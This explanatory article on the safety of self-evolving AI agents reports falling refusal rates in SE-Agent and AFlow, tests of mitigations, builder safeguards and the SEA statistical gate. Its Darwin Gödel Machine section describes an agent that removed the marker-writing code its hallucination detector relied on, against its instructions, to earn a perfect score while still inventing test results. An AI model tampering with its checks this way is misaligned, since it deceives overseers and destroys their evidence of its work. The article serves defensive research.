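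These tests did not measure the agent's safety before it began reusing tools. An agent that writes new code for every task might be just as unsafe, so the results show that reused tools are often unsafe, but not that reuse made the agent worse. The test with outside code has the same limitation. The researchers hid malicious code in copies of eight popular GitHub projects and asked models to package them as tools. The best model refused 7.3% of the 371 samples.

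AFlow searched for a better way to answer programming questions and settled on generating three answers and having a model choose among them. The model tended to choose the most detailed answer, which put refusals at a disadvantage because they contain no code. The refusal rate fell from 36.3% to 5.6%. If the three answers were independent and the system refused only when all three were refusals, the expected rate would be 0.363³, or about 4.8%. Refusals probably cluster on certain requests, so the close match may be partly luck, but the calculation shows how choosing among several answers can reduce refusals even when the model generating them has not become less safe.

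### How much the mitigations restored

An Absolute Zero model gave 18 fewer safe answers out of 400 after it evolved. Shao and colleagues then trained its weights on 1,000 examples of safe behaviour, which raised the number of safe answers by 13. The remaining gap of five is too small to distinguish from noise. The method needs outside data and has to be repeated if the system continues to evolve.

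When instructed to treat past experience in its memory as a reference and decide independently, SE-Agent recovered a little over a quarter of its lost refusals, and its bug-fixing score did not change. A safety instruction at the choosing step recovered about a quarter of AFlow's loss. Such an instruction takes little effort and is worth adding, but it is far from enough. It also has to go in the right place, which is hard to know before the workflow has evolved.

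Asking the agent to assess outside code before packaging it had the largest effect. With Qwen3-235B, this raised refusals of malicious projects from 7.3% to 69.0%, but the agent still failed to refuse nearly one in three. For tools that agents write themselves, Shao and colleagues recommend a security scan before saving and a second check before each reuse, but they did not test this.

### An agent that disabled a check

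The Darwin Gödel Machine (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) improves a coding agent by letting it edit its own code while the underlying language model stays fixed. The system starts with one simple agent and keeps an archive of its descendants. In each iteration, an agent from the archive examines records of its failures, proposes a new feature and adds it to its own code. The system tests the new version on programming tasks and adds it to the archive if it can still edit code, even if it scores below its parent.

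Over 80 iterations, the best agent's score on SWE-bench, a set of real software bugs, rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. In a second run, on the Polyglot benchmark, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents had given themselves better editing tools and learned to make several attempts and choose the best. The agent evolved on SWE-bench also solved 28.9% of Polyglot, so some of the improvement carried over.

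The interference happened in another run, where Zhang and colleagues wanted the system to fix a different problem. When the language model's context grew long, it sometimes wrote out an imaginary test run with passing results instead of running the tests. Their code placed special markers in the log whenever the agent really used a tool. If the markers also appeared in the model's own text, the model was imitating tool use, and the agent lost points.

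One agent earned the perfect score of 2.0 after only two modifications. It removed the code that wrote the markers the detector looked for, although its instructions told it not to change the markers. The model could still invent test results, but the detector could no longer catch them. Another agent reached 1.67 without removing that code, partly by deleting invented tool calls from the output.

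Zhang and colleagues report observing the problem and print the code change that caused it, but they don't say what led them to look. A perfect score after two changes would be a good reason to read the code, and because their archive recorded every edit, they could trace the score to a particular one.

The researchers had already hidden the detection functions from the agent, and found that it cheated more often when they were visible. But the detector relied on a log written by code that the agent could edit. The agent's reward rose without the intended improvement, as happens when a solver learns to persuade its judge, but here the agent did it by changing the evidence in the log.

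### Safeguards in the order a builder needs them

Before the first round, the builder should list the files, memories and settings that the loop may edit, then block its access to everything else. Zhang and colleagues ran every agent in an isolated environment (a sandbox) with strict time limits, and did not let it change the rules for selecting agents from the archive. The deployment checklist from Shao and colleagues adds limits on network and file access. It also requires human approval for high-stakes actions and for any attempt to change the system's goals or safety rules.

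The scorer and the program that records the agent's actions should both run separately from the agent, where it cannot edit them. For the Darwin Gödel Machine, that would have meant logging tool calls from outside the agent's code. The safety tests also need to stay out of the agent's memory and training data, or it may learn the answers to those particular questions.

Builders should save a version of the system after every update, including its weights, instructions, memory and tools, and the experience that led to the change. Without this record, they can't tell which task produced an unsafe skill or what else came from the same source. *SEAGym* (2026), an environment for testing self-evolving agents, saves such snapshots and replays earlier tasks on them.

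An updated agent should be retested before it goes live, using the complete new version in a fresh session with its memory and tools loaded. The test should include both harmful requests and harmless ones that look similar, because an agent that refuses everything would pass a test containing only harmful requests. If an agent carries out none of 100 harmful requests, its true rate of carrying them out could still be as high as about 3%. Lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300 requests without a failure. Memory also needs monitoring between tests, since a single bad experience can change an agent's behaviour.

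The builder should decide in advance how large a safety loss triggers a rollback to the last version that passed, just as with the rule for stopping training. The rollback must also remove any skills or notes derived from the bad update, and the experience that caused the problem should stay out of the next round. It is wise to rehearse the rollback before it is needed.

### SEA and its error budget

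Even with a well-protected scorer, a useless change will sometimes pass by luck. If each useless change has a 5% chance of passing, the agent proposes 20 of them, and the tests are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. *PACE* (2026) describes this happening when an agent compares versions on the same small test set every round. The agent gradually collects changes that looked good only on those questions.

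*Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (Sengupta, 2026) proposes a formal way to control this. The system, SEA, has a frozen base model, a small adapter, and a harness that contains the instructions, tools and memory. In the reported experiments, the adapter has no neural-network weights, only probabilities for choosing among short strategy instructions, such as one to make the smallest possible edit. A person can therefore read everything outside the base model.

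To test a change to the harness, SEA runs the old and new versions on the same tasks and calculates a cautious estimate of the improvement:

$$\text{LCB} = L_k - \varepsilon\, W$$

$L_k$ is the lower end of the plausible range for the average gain in reward. $W$ measures how far the change shifted the spread of rewards, and $\varepsilon$ sets how heavily to penalise that shift. SEA subtracts $\varepsilon W$ from $L_k$ and accepts the change if the result is no lower than a small tolerance below zero. Suppose the average gain is 0.10 and the margin of error is 0.06, so $L_k$ is 0.04. If $W$ is 0.10 and $\varepsilon$ is 0.2, the result is 0.04 − 0.02 = 0.02, and SEA accepts the change.

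The range is "anytime-valid", which means that it stays reliable however often the system checks the results and whenever it decides to stop. SEA also has an error budget $\delta_0$, a limit on the chance of accepting even one bad change over the whole run. The $k$th confirmation may use

$$\delta_k = \frac{\delta_0}{3.39\; k\, \log^2(k+1)}$$

With a budget of 5%, the first confirmation may use about 3.1%, the second 0.6% and the tenth 0.03%. These amounts never add up to more than 5%, however long the system runs. Because the amounts shrink, later changes need much stronger evidence. Each decision produces a certificate that records the outcome and how much of the budget it used.

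The certificates concern task reward, so a change that makes the agent fix more bugs but refuse fewer harmful requests could pass. The updates to SE-Agent and AFlow would have passed in much the same way. Freezing the base model does not prevent this, because both systems came to refuse fewer harmful requests while their weights were fixed.

The statistical guarantee is also incomplete. Sengupta takes each component from published work, but says nobody has proved that the combination remains valid when an agent generates its own tasks and changes. The builder also has to guess the value of the penalty $\varepsilon$.

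The experiments barely tested the gate for harness changes. When Sengupta ran the gate alone, it accepted no changes, and the main runs left it out because it took too long. With GPT-5.5, the rest of the system solved 34 of 52 software tasks, compared with 29 for a control without the algorithms. But the gate-only run, which was in effect a repeat of the control, solved 36. The difference of seven tasks between those two runs is larger than the reported gain of five.

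A builder could use the same kind of gate for safety by testing each update on harmful requests and requiring that the refusal rate not fall by more than a fixed amount. Detecting a small drop would take many requests, and more with each update as the error budget shrinks.
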